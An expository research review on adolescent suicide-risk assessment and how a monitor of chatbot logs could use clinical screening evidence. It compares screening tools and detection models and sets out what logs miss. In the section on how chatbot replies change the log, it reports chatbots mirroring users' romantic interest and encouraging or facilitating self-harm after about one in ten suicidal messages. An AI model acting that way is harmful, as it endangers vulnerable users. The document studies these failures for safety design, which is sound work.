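| DeVylder, mainly psychiatric patients | Return visit for suicidal thoughts or behaviour | 84.6% | 70.3% | 5.4% |
| DeVylder, nearly all patients | The same | 60.0% | 92.7% | 3.9% |
| Brent, 40% with psychiatric complaints | Suicide attempt, reported in an interview | 95.1% | 58.8% | 12.7% |

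The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Counting return visits to one hospital misses anyone who went elsewhere or told nobody, while an interviewer can hear about both. Parents were also in the room for some of the Baltimore screenings, and a 13-year-old may well answer differently with a parent listening. But Brent and colleagues lost touch with 30% of their sample, and those they lost were more likely to have come in with psychiatric symptoms.

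The ASQ looked more accurate in its original validation, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 88%. That study compared the ASQ's four questions with a longer questionnaire about current suicidal thoughts, so the figures measure how well the ASQ detects thoughts a patient already has and aren't evidence of how well it predicts future attempts.

DeVylder and colleagues recorded three deaths, far too few to calculate anything from. Two of those patients had screened positive. The screen did identify many people whom the hospital would otherwise have overlooked. Of the 2,241 patients who screened positive, 1,229 had come in for something other than suicidal thoughts or behaviour, such as a medical problem. But the screen also missed some obvious cases. About one in eight patients who had come in because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour screened negative. They may have stopped having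 the thoughts by the time the nurse asked, or decided not to mention them.

The published counts in the Brent study also allow a rough comparison between an acute question and a chronic one. Of the 837 adolescents who said they had thought about killing themselves in the past week, 15.9% attempted suicide within three months, compared with 17.4% of the 705 who said they had ever tried to kill themselves. Among those who went on to make an attempt, 82% had reported past-week thoughts and 75% had reported a previous attempt. Recent thoughts and past attempts were therefore about equally informative over three months. Recent thoughts might well be the better guide over three days, but the study didn't measure that.

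A longer test ranks patients by risk more accurately. Researchers often measure ranking with the AUC, the chance that a test scores a random patient who later has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. The ASQ scored 0.77 for attempts, and its past-week question alone did just as well. A computerized test that chose about 11 questions from a pool of 72, depending on earlier answers, scored 0.87, but its positive predictive value at the best cut-off was only 14.4%.

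### The Columbia scale

*Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts* (Daray, Grendas and colleagues, 2025) is the first meta-analysis of whether the Columbia scale predicts suicide attempts. It covers 28 studies, about half in adolescents and young adults. Most of the studies followed participants for at least three months. The results are reported as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a later attempt in people with and without a given characteristic.

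Past suicidal behaviour had an odds ratio of 3.14, so if 4% of patients without such a history make an attempt, about 12% of patients with one would. Each step up the five-level scale of suicidal thoughts multiplied the odds by 1.46, so someone at the top level would have about four and a half times the odds of someone at the bottom. Each point on the separate scale for the intensity of those thoughts multiplied the odds by 1.11.

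These associations are real but modest, and those for past behaviour may be overestimated. Results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Posner, who led the scale's development, co-wrote the paper. Daray and colleagues chose not to pool sensitivity or specificity because follow-up times differed so much between studies, so the paper has no equivalent of the ASQ figures. Only two of the studies looked at deaths, both in adults.

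The individual adolescent studies are small. *Which youth with suicidal ideation* (Dobin and Brent, 2026) reviewed 52 studies of how young people move from suicidal thoughts to suicidal acts. One followed 178 psychiatric emergency patients aged 13 to 17 for a year and found that each extra point in the intensity of suicidal thoughts raised the odds of an attempt by 9%. Another followed 85 high-risk Danish adolescents and found that a past attempt multiplied the odds of another soon afterwards by 11 to 17. With only 85 patients, a few more or fewer attempts could change that estimate a lot.

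Across the whole review, the best predictors were features of the suicidal thoughts, especially a plan or intent, long duration and a lack of control over them. In a national survey of US adolescents, 61% of those who had ever had suicidal thoughts and a plan had attempted suicide, compared with 20% of those who had thoughts but no plan. The adolescents were reporting on their past, so the survey can't show how many people with a plan today will go on to act.

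All these tools also depend on what people are willing to admit. Dobin and Brent cite a meta-analysis in which slightly under half of suicidal people disclosed their thoughts.

### How quickly suicidal thoughts rise and fall

A yearly questionnaire can't show what happens within a day, so researchers send people short surveys on their phones several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment.

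A 2017 study by Kleiman and colleagues did the most to establish it in this field. According to *Proximal Risk for Suicide*, 90 adults who had recently attempted suicide, some recruited from Reddit and others from hospital wards, answered four prompts a day for up to 28 days. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* reports that, among 54 of them, about a third of the ratings of suicidal ideation differed by at least one standard deviation from the previous rating, usually made a few hours earlier. The ratings showed no clear upward or downward trend.

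Suicidal thoughts are partly stable, however. *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time* cites work by Hallensleben and colleagues, in which changes within the same person accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings of passive suicidal thoughts and 36% for active ones. The rest came from some people having more suicidal thoughts than others throughout the study, which is roughly what the clinical idea of a baseline would predict.

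Studies of adolescents have mostly used daily or fortnightly surveys. King, Harness and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Prevention in Youth*, describe a study in which Czyz and colleagues texted daily surveys to 78 adolescents for four weeks after they left a psychiatric hospital. The best model of next-day suicidal thoughts used earlier suicidal thoughts, hopelessness, feeling like a burden, and confidence in coping. It required both a person's average over several days and how far the previous day differed from that average. A model without earlier suicidal thoughts still did reasonably well, which could help with teenagers who don't disclose them.

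In a larger study, researchers texted 1,094 at-risk adolescents every two weeks for 18 months and interviewed 105 who reported a suicide attempt. They asked about the 24 hours before the attempt and an earlier 24-hour period. Comparing each adolescent with themselves removes the effect of anything that stays constant, including their history. Both the adolescents and their parents described more talk of suicide, more withdrawal from people or activities, and more trouble sleeping in the 24 hours before the attempt than in the earlier period. The odds ratio for withdrawal was 15, but the plausible range was 3 to 89. Everyone interviewed also knew that an attempt had followed, which may have affected what they remembered.

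Most of this research predicts suicidal thoughts rather than attempts. *Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 momentary-assessment studies and described the short-term predictors of suicide risk as still largely unknown. Studies that last a few weeks probably record too few attempts to predict them. People also tire of the surveys, so longer studies have to ask fewer questions. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect*, a six-month study of outpatients in Madrid, asked only two to four a day.

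For a monitor, the speed of these changes matters more than their exact size. If suicidal thoughts can rise sharply within hours, a system that scores messages in a nightly batch could miss a whole crisis. It would have scored Ruth's message long after she closed the app. Acute risk detection therefore has to score each message as it arrives, and a calm conversation in the morning is little reassurance by the evening. A summary of the user's history changes slowly and could update once a day. However, more frequent checks will also find more spikes in suicidal thinking, most of which pass without an attempt.

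### Health records and phones

Franklin and Ribeiro thought prediction would improve if software combined hundreds of factors. When this is tried on hospital records, it predicts suicidal acts better than single risk factors do.

*How to Stratify Post-ED Suicide Risk in Mental Health Visits*, a clinical guide from the publisher of *The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, describes models that predict suicidal events in the 180 days after an emergency visit for a mental health disorder. Models using only age, sex, race, ethnicity and insurance had an AUC of 0.71 for nonfatal events and 0.68 for deaths. Adding details of the visit and history from the previous 180 days raised these to 0.87 and 0.79.

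Suicidal thoughts at the visit were the top predictor of nonfatal events, while male sex, depressive disorders and white race were the top predictors of death. A system trained on attempts may therefore be poor at detecting the people most likely to die. Nobody compared the models with clinicians' own judgements. An AUC of 0.87 is about the same as the computerized questionnaire's, which used 11 questions.

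Phone location data can signal risk without relying on what anyone says. In a 2025 study by Auerbach and colleagues, included in Dobin and Brent's review, phones recorded the locations of 186 high-risk adolescents. When a teenager spent much more of a week at home than usual for them (one standard deviation more), the odds of a suicidal event the following week were about double. The plausible range was 1.15 to 3.45 times, so the true effect could be quite small. The study is still a useful example of measuring change against a person's own baseline.

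### Does rating acute and chronic risk separately predict better?

In a fairly simple direct test, clinicians would give each patient one overall rating as well as separate acute and chronic ratings, and researchers would compare how well each approach identified the patients who attempted suicide. The 52 youth studies in the 2026 review tested a wide range of predictors, including hair cortisol and nightmares, but none made this comparison. Someone may have run such a test among veterans, where the scheme began, but there appears to be none for teenagers.

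Indirect evidence mildly supports considering both recent and long-term signs. In Czyz's model, a person's average and their latest change both contributed to the prediction, and the ASQ's questions about the past week and the patient's lifetime were each informative. Among 376 adolescent inpatients, those whose suicidal thoughts stayed high over time had two to four times the odds of a later attempt compared with those whose thoughts declined or stayed mild. But in a community study of 552 young people, the boys most likely to attempt suicide later were those whose suicidal thoughts had been decreasing.

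Rating acute and chronic risk separately is reasonable because they require different care, but there is no good evidence yet that it improves the prediction of suicidal acts.

### The British advice against risk scales

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. Because of this record, its 2022 guideline on self-harm advises clinicians not to use risk scales or low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. It advises them instead to find out what each person needs and how to keep them safe.

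Supporters of structured assessment can reply that its purpose is to plan care. Asking about plans, intent and past attempts helps a clinician decide what to put in a safety plan and how soon to see the patient again, neither of which requires predicting whether the patient will attempt suicide. NICE recommends much the same conversation, but disagrees with these supporters about whether the resulting risk category should decide what care the patient gets.

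I think NICE has the better of that argument where a low rating closes a door.

In near-universal screening at a Baltimore hospital, 40% of the patients who came back in a suicidal crisis had screened negative. The case against using risk ratings is weaker where a false alarm leads only to a conversation. King and colleagues estimated that screening an adolescent in an emergency department costs $5.77, including any follow-up evaluation.

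However, planning care helps only if the care works. In the recent large trials that King and colleagues reviewed, no intervention reduced suicidal thoughts or attempts among young people overall. The benefits of the best-supported treatment, a form of dialectical behaviour therapy for adolescents, faded over time.

### What a monitor can borrow

Clinical tools are accurate enough to decide which adolescents to talk to first. In the Brent study, those who screened positive were about 24 times as likely to attempt suicide within three months as those who screened negative. But seven in eight of those who screened positive made no attempt in that time, so a positive screen is a poor basis for telling a parent that their child will attempt suicide.

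A monitor can therefore use the clinical distinctions to decide how quickly to respond. Stated intent, a plan or recent preparations call for a fast response, and a long history calls for a slower one. The monitor shouldn't assign a user a probability of suicide, and a company that advertises its monitor as predicting suicide is claiming more than clinicians can do face to face. A low score shouldn't remove a user's access to support, such as a helpline number or the option of talking to a person.

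Ruth has stated an intention and chosen a day, so her message needs a response that night, even without an estimate of her chance of dying.

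## What a chat log lacks that a clinical interview has

Josie's doctor asked her about nearly everything the table of acute and chronic risk depends on, and asked her mother about much of it too. A monitor has only what a teenager happened to type, so much of the table stays blank, and it's easy to mistake a blank entry for evidence of lower risk.

### The table's inputs, one by one

The ratings below are judgements, and there is little to check them against. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a research review for the helpline Crisis Text Line, found that no evaluation had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots.

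| Input | How a clinician finds out | Does a log show it? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Asks directly | Sometimes | Users who don't mention it may still have it |
| Plan | Asks every patient | Sometimes | Users may describe part of a plan, or none |
| Ability to stay safe | Makes a safety plan with the patient; asks the parent | Hardly ever | It depends on what the user does later and who is at home |
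| Past attempts | Asks when, why and with what intent; checks with the parent | Sometimes | They may be older than the account |
| Diagnosis | Reads the records and examines the patient | Sometimes | The user may be guessing |
| Coping | Asks what helps | Sometimes | The log mostly shows one way of coping, which is chatting |
| Support | Asks about trusted adults; meets the parent | Sometimes | The log has only the user's side of each relationship |
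| Access to means | Asks the patient and parent how the family stores dangerous items | Hardly ever | Users seldom have a reason to mention it |

A chat log doesn't reliably show any of the eight. It can show that something is present, but it is poor evidence that something is absent. It can't establish any of the four conditions for low acute risk, such as having no plan, so a monitor may find reason to raise a user's acute risk rating but never to rate it low.

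Ruth's message shows intent but not whether she can stay safe, so her risk could be high or intermediate by the table's criteria. The sensible course is to treat it as high until somebody has talked to her.

A single statement, however blunt, can't rule out a plan. For this reason, when Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) wrote test messages based on the Columbia scale for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, they labelled the most serious ones "level 4 or 5".

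The chronic half of the table has a different problem, because a long log can be mistaken for a long history. If Josie had opened an account at 15 and chatted every day for a year, the log would still leave out her attempt at 14 unless she brought it up. Saltz and Leibowicz note that most AI systems have no access to such history. These systems also lack a safe way to ask for medical history that complies with US health privacy law.

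Chatbots might misjudge risk even when they have the missing history. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* (Lauderdale, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) gave three chatbots the acute and chronic table and written cases of four veterans, with the relevant history included, and compared their ratings with those of 42 clinicians. The chatbots rated the most acute case as less acute than the clinicians did, and the least acute case as more acute. Their chronic ratings were mostly similar to the clinicians'. But their treatment advice followed their chronic ratings rather than their acute ones, which is the mistake the table is meant to prevent. One chatbot recommended hospital for all four veterans. The study tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and an early Gemini, so current models may well do better.

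### Nobody has to ask the follow-up question

When a teenager tells a clinician about suicidal thoughts, the clinician's job includes asking more. Under NIMH's guide, the clinician asks about a plan regardless of the patient's earlier answers, and asks a further question if the patient says they don't have a plan.

Chatbots do not always ask about a user's safety. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. In 72.6% of the conversations, the chatbot asked about the user's safety in its first reply. Whether it asked in later replies depended heavily on the product.

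| Chatbot | Replies asking about safety while the user refused help | Replies asking about safety after the change of subject | Replies advising the user to secure dangerous items, while the user refused help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.0% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.2% | 53.9% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100.0% | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.0% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

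Two teenagers in the same mental state could therefore leave very different logs. One who used GPT-5.6 Luna would probably have answered several questions about her safety, while one who used Grok 4.7 might have answered hardly any. A reviewer comparing the logs might conclude that the first teenager was in more danger.

Questions about support were rare everywhere. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 2.0% asked what was stopping them. The researchers tested the models without the instructions and filters that companies add to their apps, and the simulated user had no stated age. The rates on a real teenager's account could therefore differ.

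### No second account

Parents can tell a clinician about changes in sleep, appetite and time spent with friends, and about suicide attempts among family and close friends. A monitor has nobody to ask. Callum, for example, mentions his friends less than he used to. His mother would know whether he has stopped seeing them, and his school would know whether he eats lunch alone. A monitor with only the log can't tell whether he is seeing his friends less or just talking about them less to the chatbot.

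But half of parents didn't know about their adolescent's suicidal thoughts, according to *Parents and Teens Don't See Eye to Eye on Suicide Risk* (2019), a Children's Hospital of Philadelphia summary of a study of more than 5,000 young people. In the same study, Jones and Boyd found that 48% of adolescents denied suicidal thoughts that their parents had reported.

*Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* shows what a second account adds. In this study of Latinx families, both the young person and the caregiver reported the young person's suicidal thoughts in 5.0% of pairs, only the young person did in 8.3%, and only the caregiver did in 2.5%. Asking only the young people would have identified suicidal thoughts in 13.3% of pairs, compared with 15.8% when both were asked. If all the reports were accurate, the young people denied suicidal thoughts in about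 one case in six, and only their caregivers reported them.

So losing the parent's account is a real loss, but a smaller one than losing the chance to question the teenager.

### Split logs and silence

Users can also spread their conversations over several services, delete them, or share an account. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* that nothing stops a person from switching to another account.

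A rule that counts messages can easily fail when one person uses several services or several people share an account. One such rule flags a user with ten messages scoring above 0.4 in thirty days. If Callum writes 14 such messages in that time, half to his AI companion and half to a general chatbot, each service counts seven and neither flags him. If two brothers share an account and write six each, the service counts twelve and flags them as one user, though neither brother reached ten.

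Silence is harder to interpret in a chat log, where it appears only as a gap between timestamps. If Callum writes nothing for two weeks, he may feel better, he may have moved to another app, or he may be in more danger and have stopped telling anyone. In a clinic, silence usually prompts someone to act. A patient who refuses to answer the ASQ counts as a positive screen, and the nurse phones within 48 hours if possible.

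Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Reports of suicidal thoughts may well be missing in this way. Morrin (2026) writes in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (*JMIR Mental Health*) that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. In *Characterizing Silence*, Spears, Shin and Cha (2025) surveyed 154 adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Those who had told no family member or peer tended to have the thoughts more often.

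A monitor that scores each quiet day as zero will therefore show risk falling when it has no information about the user. It should record "no data" instead. What silence suggests also depends on the user's last message. A user who goes quiet for two weeks after chemistry homework is probably on a school holiday, but even two hours of silence after Ruth's message is a reason to act.

### How the chatbot's replies change the log

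Users write most of their messages in reply to the chatbot, and what it wrote can affect what they disclose next. Each message is therefore not an independent reading of a user's state.

Morrin argues that risk often builds gradually over a long dialogue, without a single tipping point. In multi-turn tests, a chatbot's expressions of empathy and talk of a relationship usually first appear after the second turn and then escalate. Tests that grade only one reply, such as the last, miss this. He therefore wants evaluators to examine whole dialogues turn by turn, recording when signs of risk first appear, how they build, and whether the chatbot's safety measures last. He also wants researchers to ask users afterwards how agitated they feel, how strongly they want to continue, and how they slept, because people in very different states can write similar things.

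The article is a viewpoint, and its evidence for gradual drift comes mostly from simulated conversations and publicly reported cases, which can't show how common drift is. It also gives some evidence that drift may depend on the model. In OpenAI's tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm instructions, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations got longer, while the October version did better in long conversations.

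*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them, according to the users or their families. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side.

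The same logs contained 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings after about two-thirds of these messages, discouraged self-harm or pointed to help after 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about one in ten. These findings are correlational, and people who were already unwell may have written more and drawn out warmer replies. The only four participants who gave their details were aged 30 to 55.

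A chatbot could also make users say less. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), researchers and therapists tested a model on conversations in which the user disclosed more and more risk factors. The model seemed to withdraw as the user disclosed more, and it often failed to acknowledge the disclosures. A teenager who gets that response may stop mentioning the subject. According to *Suicidal and self-harm behaviors in emergency psychiatry*, patients are more likely to disclose suicidal thoughts when they feel understood and not judged.

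The chatbot's own questions are the simplest example of this problem for a monitor that counts references. Suppose Callum's companion asks him four times in week three whether he is having dark thoughts, and he says yes twice. In week nine it asks ten times, and he says yes five times. The monitor's count rises from two to five, although he said yes to half the questions in both weeks.

The number of safety questions a chatbot asks can change overnight when a company updates its model. After the change of subject in Nepal and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies and its successor in 53.9%. A user who moved from one to the other might seem to improve that day only because the chatbot asked less often. A monitor should therefore store which model version wrote each reply and whether the user raised the subject or was answering a question. An answer to a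 direct question is still good evidence, and a "no" is much more informative than no answer. But a count that mixes answers with unprompted remarks partly reflects how often the chatbot asks.

### What a log has that an interview lacks

An interview relies on memory. Clinicians following NIMH's guide ask about the past few weeks, and a teenager may not remember how last Saturday night felt, or may not want to. A chat log shows what they wrote that night and when they wrote it.

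Young people also mention some of the table's inputs without being asked. Ali, Qadir and colleagues (2024), in *I'm gonna KMS*, studied private Instagram conversations donated by 151 people aged 13 to 21. Some told friends about current urges to harm themselves, past attempts and recovery, although most of the suicide-related language was exaggeration or humour. They were writing to friends, and may disclose either more or less to a chatbot.

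Clinicians don't hear everything. Spears and colleagues cite a study in which 39% of young people with access to a mental health provider never told the provider about their suicidal thoughts. In another, 17% to 36% of adolescents with a history of treatment hid self-injury, suicidal thoughts or attempts from their providers. The common reasons were fear of losing control over what happened next, of parents finding out, and of being hospitalized.

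Parents and friends often don't hear about suicidal thoughts either. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* cites estimates that 35% to 43% of young people with a history of self-injury or suicidal thoughts never tell their parents. In Spears and colleagues' own sample, 27.9% had told no family member or peer. That figure excludes 30 adolescents who had told everyone in their lives. Including them lowers it to about 23%, close to the 22% in one earlier study. Yet the adolescents who had told no family or peers did disclose their suicidal thoughts in an anonymous web survey, so some young people will type things they haven't told anyone close to them.

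It is less certain whether they type it to a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody that they did so. They could still have told their mother, for example, how they felt. The survey asked about feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, not about suicide. Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to use a chatbot for advice, so many use one in addition to seeing a clinician.

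Individual cases show that the gap can be very large. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in 2025. Her mother told NPR that Sophie's parents, closest friend and therapist had not known how bad things were. They later found nearly 1,800 pages of logs in which she had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. The chatbot had suggested professional help and a helpline, but her mother says it never assessed her risk as a therapist would have. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses, with safeguards designed to identify distress and guide users to real-world help.

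Her mother also believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have opened up to someone, though nobody can check this. If she is right, the log was so complete partly because her daughter told the chatbot what she would otherwise have told other people.

### Having the chatbot ask

If a chat log mainly lacks a direct question about suicide, the chatbot could ask one. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots might act as "gatekeepers". Gatekeepers are ordinary people who learn to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and refer them to it. The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) are an obvious set for a chatbot to use.

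Callum has mentioned in his chat log that he used to hurt himself, but nobody reading his messages could tell whether he has ever attempted suicide. Asking him one question from the ASQ might settle this.

The ASQ, however, directly covers only one of the table's eight inputs, past attempts. It also covers current suicidal thoughts, which are a reason to ask about intent but don't establish it, and it leaves out the other six inputs. The Columbia screener would add intent and a plan, but ability to stay safe and access to means would still need a longer conversation.

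*An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* cites research showing that talking to young people about suicide doesn't raise the risk of attempts, and that adolescents in distress often welcome the conversation. This is evidence against the worry that asking could put the idea in a teenager's head, at least when a person asks.

Validity is the bigger difficulty. RHYTTAC's *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (NIMH) and Toolkit* describes a nurse or clinician asking the questions aloud, and the ASQ's accuracy figures come from emergency departments, so they may not apply to a chatbot. Teenagers might be more honest with software because it can't look shocked, or less honest if they suspect that answering yes will alert their parents. A chatbot could also ask every night instead of once per visit, and users would soon learn which answers bring up the helpline message. Refusing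 to answer would be weaker evidence of risk too, since a user who ignores the question may just be bored.

Having a model fill in the answers from old messages doesn't solve this problem. If nobody asked the user about a plan, the model's answer is only a guess. Researchers have tried sorting social media posts by the levels of the Columbia scale, but *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025) describes the accuracy and reliability of such systems as underexplored.

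NIMH also wants a trained clinician to follow up positive screens. In the Baltimore emergency department, about 15% of patients screened positive. At that rate, a service that screened 10,000 teenagers would have 1,500 to assess, though its users would probably be less ill than emergency patients. According to NovoPsych, which publishes psychological tests online, a third to a half of positive screens are positive only because of the question about past attempts. That would be 500 to 750 of the 1,500, many of whom might be in no present danger. A chatbot could at least ask that question once and store the answer.

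Asking whether a user is having suicidal thoughts right now is easiest to justify when they have just brought up suicide, because the answer could determine how quickly a human needs to step in. Screening every teenage user is harder to justify until researchers have compared what teenagers tell a chatbot with what they tell a clinician the same day.

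## Reading a single disclosure

The monitor has to assess a message like Ruth's within seconds. A single "suicide risk" score combines several judgements. If the monitor makes these judgements one at a time, its designers can see which one was wrong.

### Four decisions, in order

1. Is the message about the user, about somebody else, or part of a story or joke?
2. Is it about the present or the past?
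3. Does it describe self-harm, suicidal thoughts, a plan, intent or preparation?
4. Do the nearby messages change any of these answers?

Teenagers mention suicide to chatbots for many reasons. They may be worried about a friend, writing an essay on a play in which a character dies, or complaining about homework. These reasons can overlap, since people joke about things they mean, and a user may give their own thoughts to a character in a role-play. A classifier should estimate how likely each reason is instead of picking one. If there's a fair chance that the message is about the user, the monitor should assume it is.

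The second decision needs a more precise time than "past." A suicide attempt last week is a common sign of high acute risk, while a 17-year-old's attempt at age 13 is mostly evidence about chronic risk. If the message gives no date, the monitor should record the date as unknown and not treat the danger as over.

One message can also contain several items from the third decision, and the most serious one should determine how quickly the service responds. Some answers follow from others. For example, someone with a current plan to end their life is having suicidal thoughts, so ordinary software can fill in that answer without running a model. But self-harm doesn't imply suicidal thoughts, so the monitor should record any wish to die separately.

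Nearby messages can make a disclosure more or less worrying. Laughter or a pasted homework question may show that an alarming line is harmless, while a goodbye earlier in the evening may make a mild one alarming. Retractions are harder to interpret. A user who writes "just joking" straight after the chatbot shows a helpline number may mean it, or may want to stop talking about the subject. The retraction should count for very little if the original message named a day for the self-harm.

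Context may come later, or never, as in Ruth's case. The monitor should score each message when it arrives and again after the next few messages, to catch anything it missed the first time.

### When one message is enough

The table below shows how the clinical criteria for acute risk apply to a monitor that has no other information about the user. "Now" means during the same conversation.

| What the message shows | Acute warning sign? | Reason to act with no history? |
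|---|---|---|
| Preparation, such as goodbye letters | Yes | Yes, now, even if the user denies intent |
| Present intent, with or without a plan | Yes | Yes, now |
| A current plan, with intent unclear | Yes | Yes, now, starting with a question about intent |
| An attempt in the past few days or weeks | Yes | Yes, now; the user may also need a doctor |
| Present suicidal thoughts, with no plan or intent mentioned | Possibly | Yes, enough to ask a direct question now |
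| A fresh self-inflicted injury, with no wish to die mentioned | Not by itself | Yes, because of the injury |
| Self-harm or an attempt years ago | No | No, but worth storing |
| Somebody else in danger | Not for the user | Yes, to help the user get help for that person |
| A joke, story or song lyric | No | No, unless nearby messages suggest otherwise |

A national panel's list of warning signs for young people supports most of these answers. *24-Hour warning signs for adolescent suicide attempts* (King, Gipson Allen and colleagues, 2023) gives the panel's four signs: talking about suicide or making plans for it, expressing hopelessness, severe emotional pain, and worrying or marked changes in behaviour. A single message can show the first three, but recognising a change in behaviour usually requires earlier behaviour to compare it with.

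King and colleagues also provide evidence that a monitor shouldn't wait for a pattern. They compared the 24 hours before a suicide attempt with an earlier period, usually the previous day. Besides talk of suicide, the signs that distinguished the two periods included self-hatred, feeling like a burden and serious conflict with parents. They cite another study in which two-thirds of the steps in planning an attempt took place within 12 hours of it. A rule that requires ten messages in thirty days could easily miss signs and planning that appear so close to an attempt.

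The study doesn't show how often talk of suicide leads to an attempt, because it interviewed only adolescents who had made one.

Ruth writes about herself and the coming days, and she states an intention and a chosen day. That is enough to act on, and the nearby messages about chemistry don't change it. Callum also writes about himself and the present when he says he is worn out with life, but he mentions no plan or intent. Any one of his messages about this is a reason for the chatbot to ask a question.

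### Telling a disclosure from a joke

The most relevant evidence on the first decision comes from messages between teenagers and their friends. In *Triaging Casual From Critical* (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2026), Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues trained several models using the young people's private Instagram conversations that Ali and colleagues had labelled. A small language model called DistilBERT did best.

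DistilBERT was 99% accurate at spotting messages about self-harm or suicide, and 88% accurate when the researchers removed the obvious keywords. When sorting such messages into personal disclosures, talk about other people, and exaggeration or humour, it was 89% accurate on single messages and 91% accurate with a stretch of conversation, typically 15 to 20 messages.

| True category | Share the model identified from single messages | Share it identified with context |
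|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration or humour | 97% | 94% |
| Somebody else's experience | 78% | 95% |
| The user's own disclosure | 73% | 79% |

For a monitor, the most important result is how many personal disclosures the model missed, which the overall accuracy does not show. The model missed 27% when it read single messages and 21% when it also had context. Context mostly helped it recognise talk about other people.

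The direction of the errors is also worrying. Of the 83 mistakes Qadir and colleagues analysed, 39 were real disclosures that the model classified as exaggeration, and only 15 were the reverse. Teenagers often use the same slang for both, so a model that learns to ignore the slang will also miss some real disclosures.

Context might be less useful for interpreting messages in a chatbot log. In the Instagram conversations, a friend's reply often showed whether a message was a joke, since friends tend to laugh at jokes and plead with someone who seems serious. A chatbot lacks a friend's knowledge of the user and may give the same careful answer in both cases.

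The scores may also be too high. Researchers, not the teenagers themselves, decided which messages were jokes. The team also added reworded copies of conversations to its data, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it separated the test data from the training data before or after making the copies. If it separated them afterwards, the model may have been tested on near-duplicates of conversations it was trained on.

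### Telling when the danger appears

A live monitor needs to recognise danger when a message arrives, which is harder than recognising it in a finished conversation. Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*. They used GPT-5 to turn Reddit posts into 600 dialogues of about 15 turns each. The posts came from *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test covering seven types of crisis, including suicidal ideation, domestic violence and child abuse.

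Four mental health professionals labelled the dialogues turn by turn. They marked an "alert" at the first ambiguous sign of a crisis and a "confirm" where the type of crisis became clear. They also noted whether each crisis was past or ongoing. Models then processed the dialogues one user message at a time.

The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

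| Model | Right crisis anywhere in the dialogue | Right crisis at the right message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.1 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.6 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.0 | 48.9 |

Strict scoring explains part of the drop. A model that identified the right crisis one message late got no credit, although the delay might be a minute on a live service. But the early signs were also hard to spot, and every model did worst on alerts. The open model gpt-oss-120b labelled 127 of the 237 alerts as no crisis. Qwen2.5-72B, another open model, made the opposite error and flagged 24.5% of the messages in which the clinicians saw no crisis.

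Models also confused past and present. In one dialogue, a user described an abusive relationship in the past tense although the crisis was ongoing. All six models in the paper's error analysis labelled the crisis as over. A monitor that relies on verb tense could make the same mistake with suicidal thoughts.

People don't always agree on the timing either. Byun and colleagues report agreement of 0.51 to 0.75 between clinicians on the turns they labelled as crises, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. In a study of 662 conversations, *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), annotators mostly flagged risk at the same turn.

 

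By contrast, *DistressBench* (2026) reports that clinicians' turn-by-turn safety labels were unreliable. Exactly when risk appears is partly a matter of opinion, so a monitor's designers shouldn't expect a model to match one clinician's labels perfectly.

### Comparing models with clinicians

Few studies compare models with clinicians on real messages from young people. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis chat service for people up to 25. All the users in the sample were female and at least 14. Four trained counsellors and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that is now several generations old, rated each transcript on a 16-item suicide risk scale.

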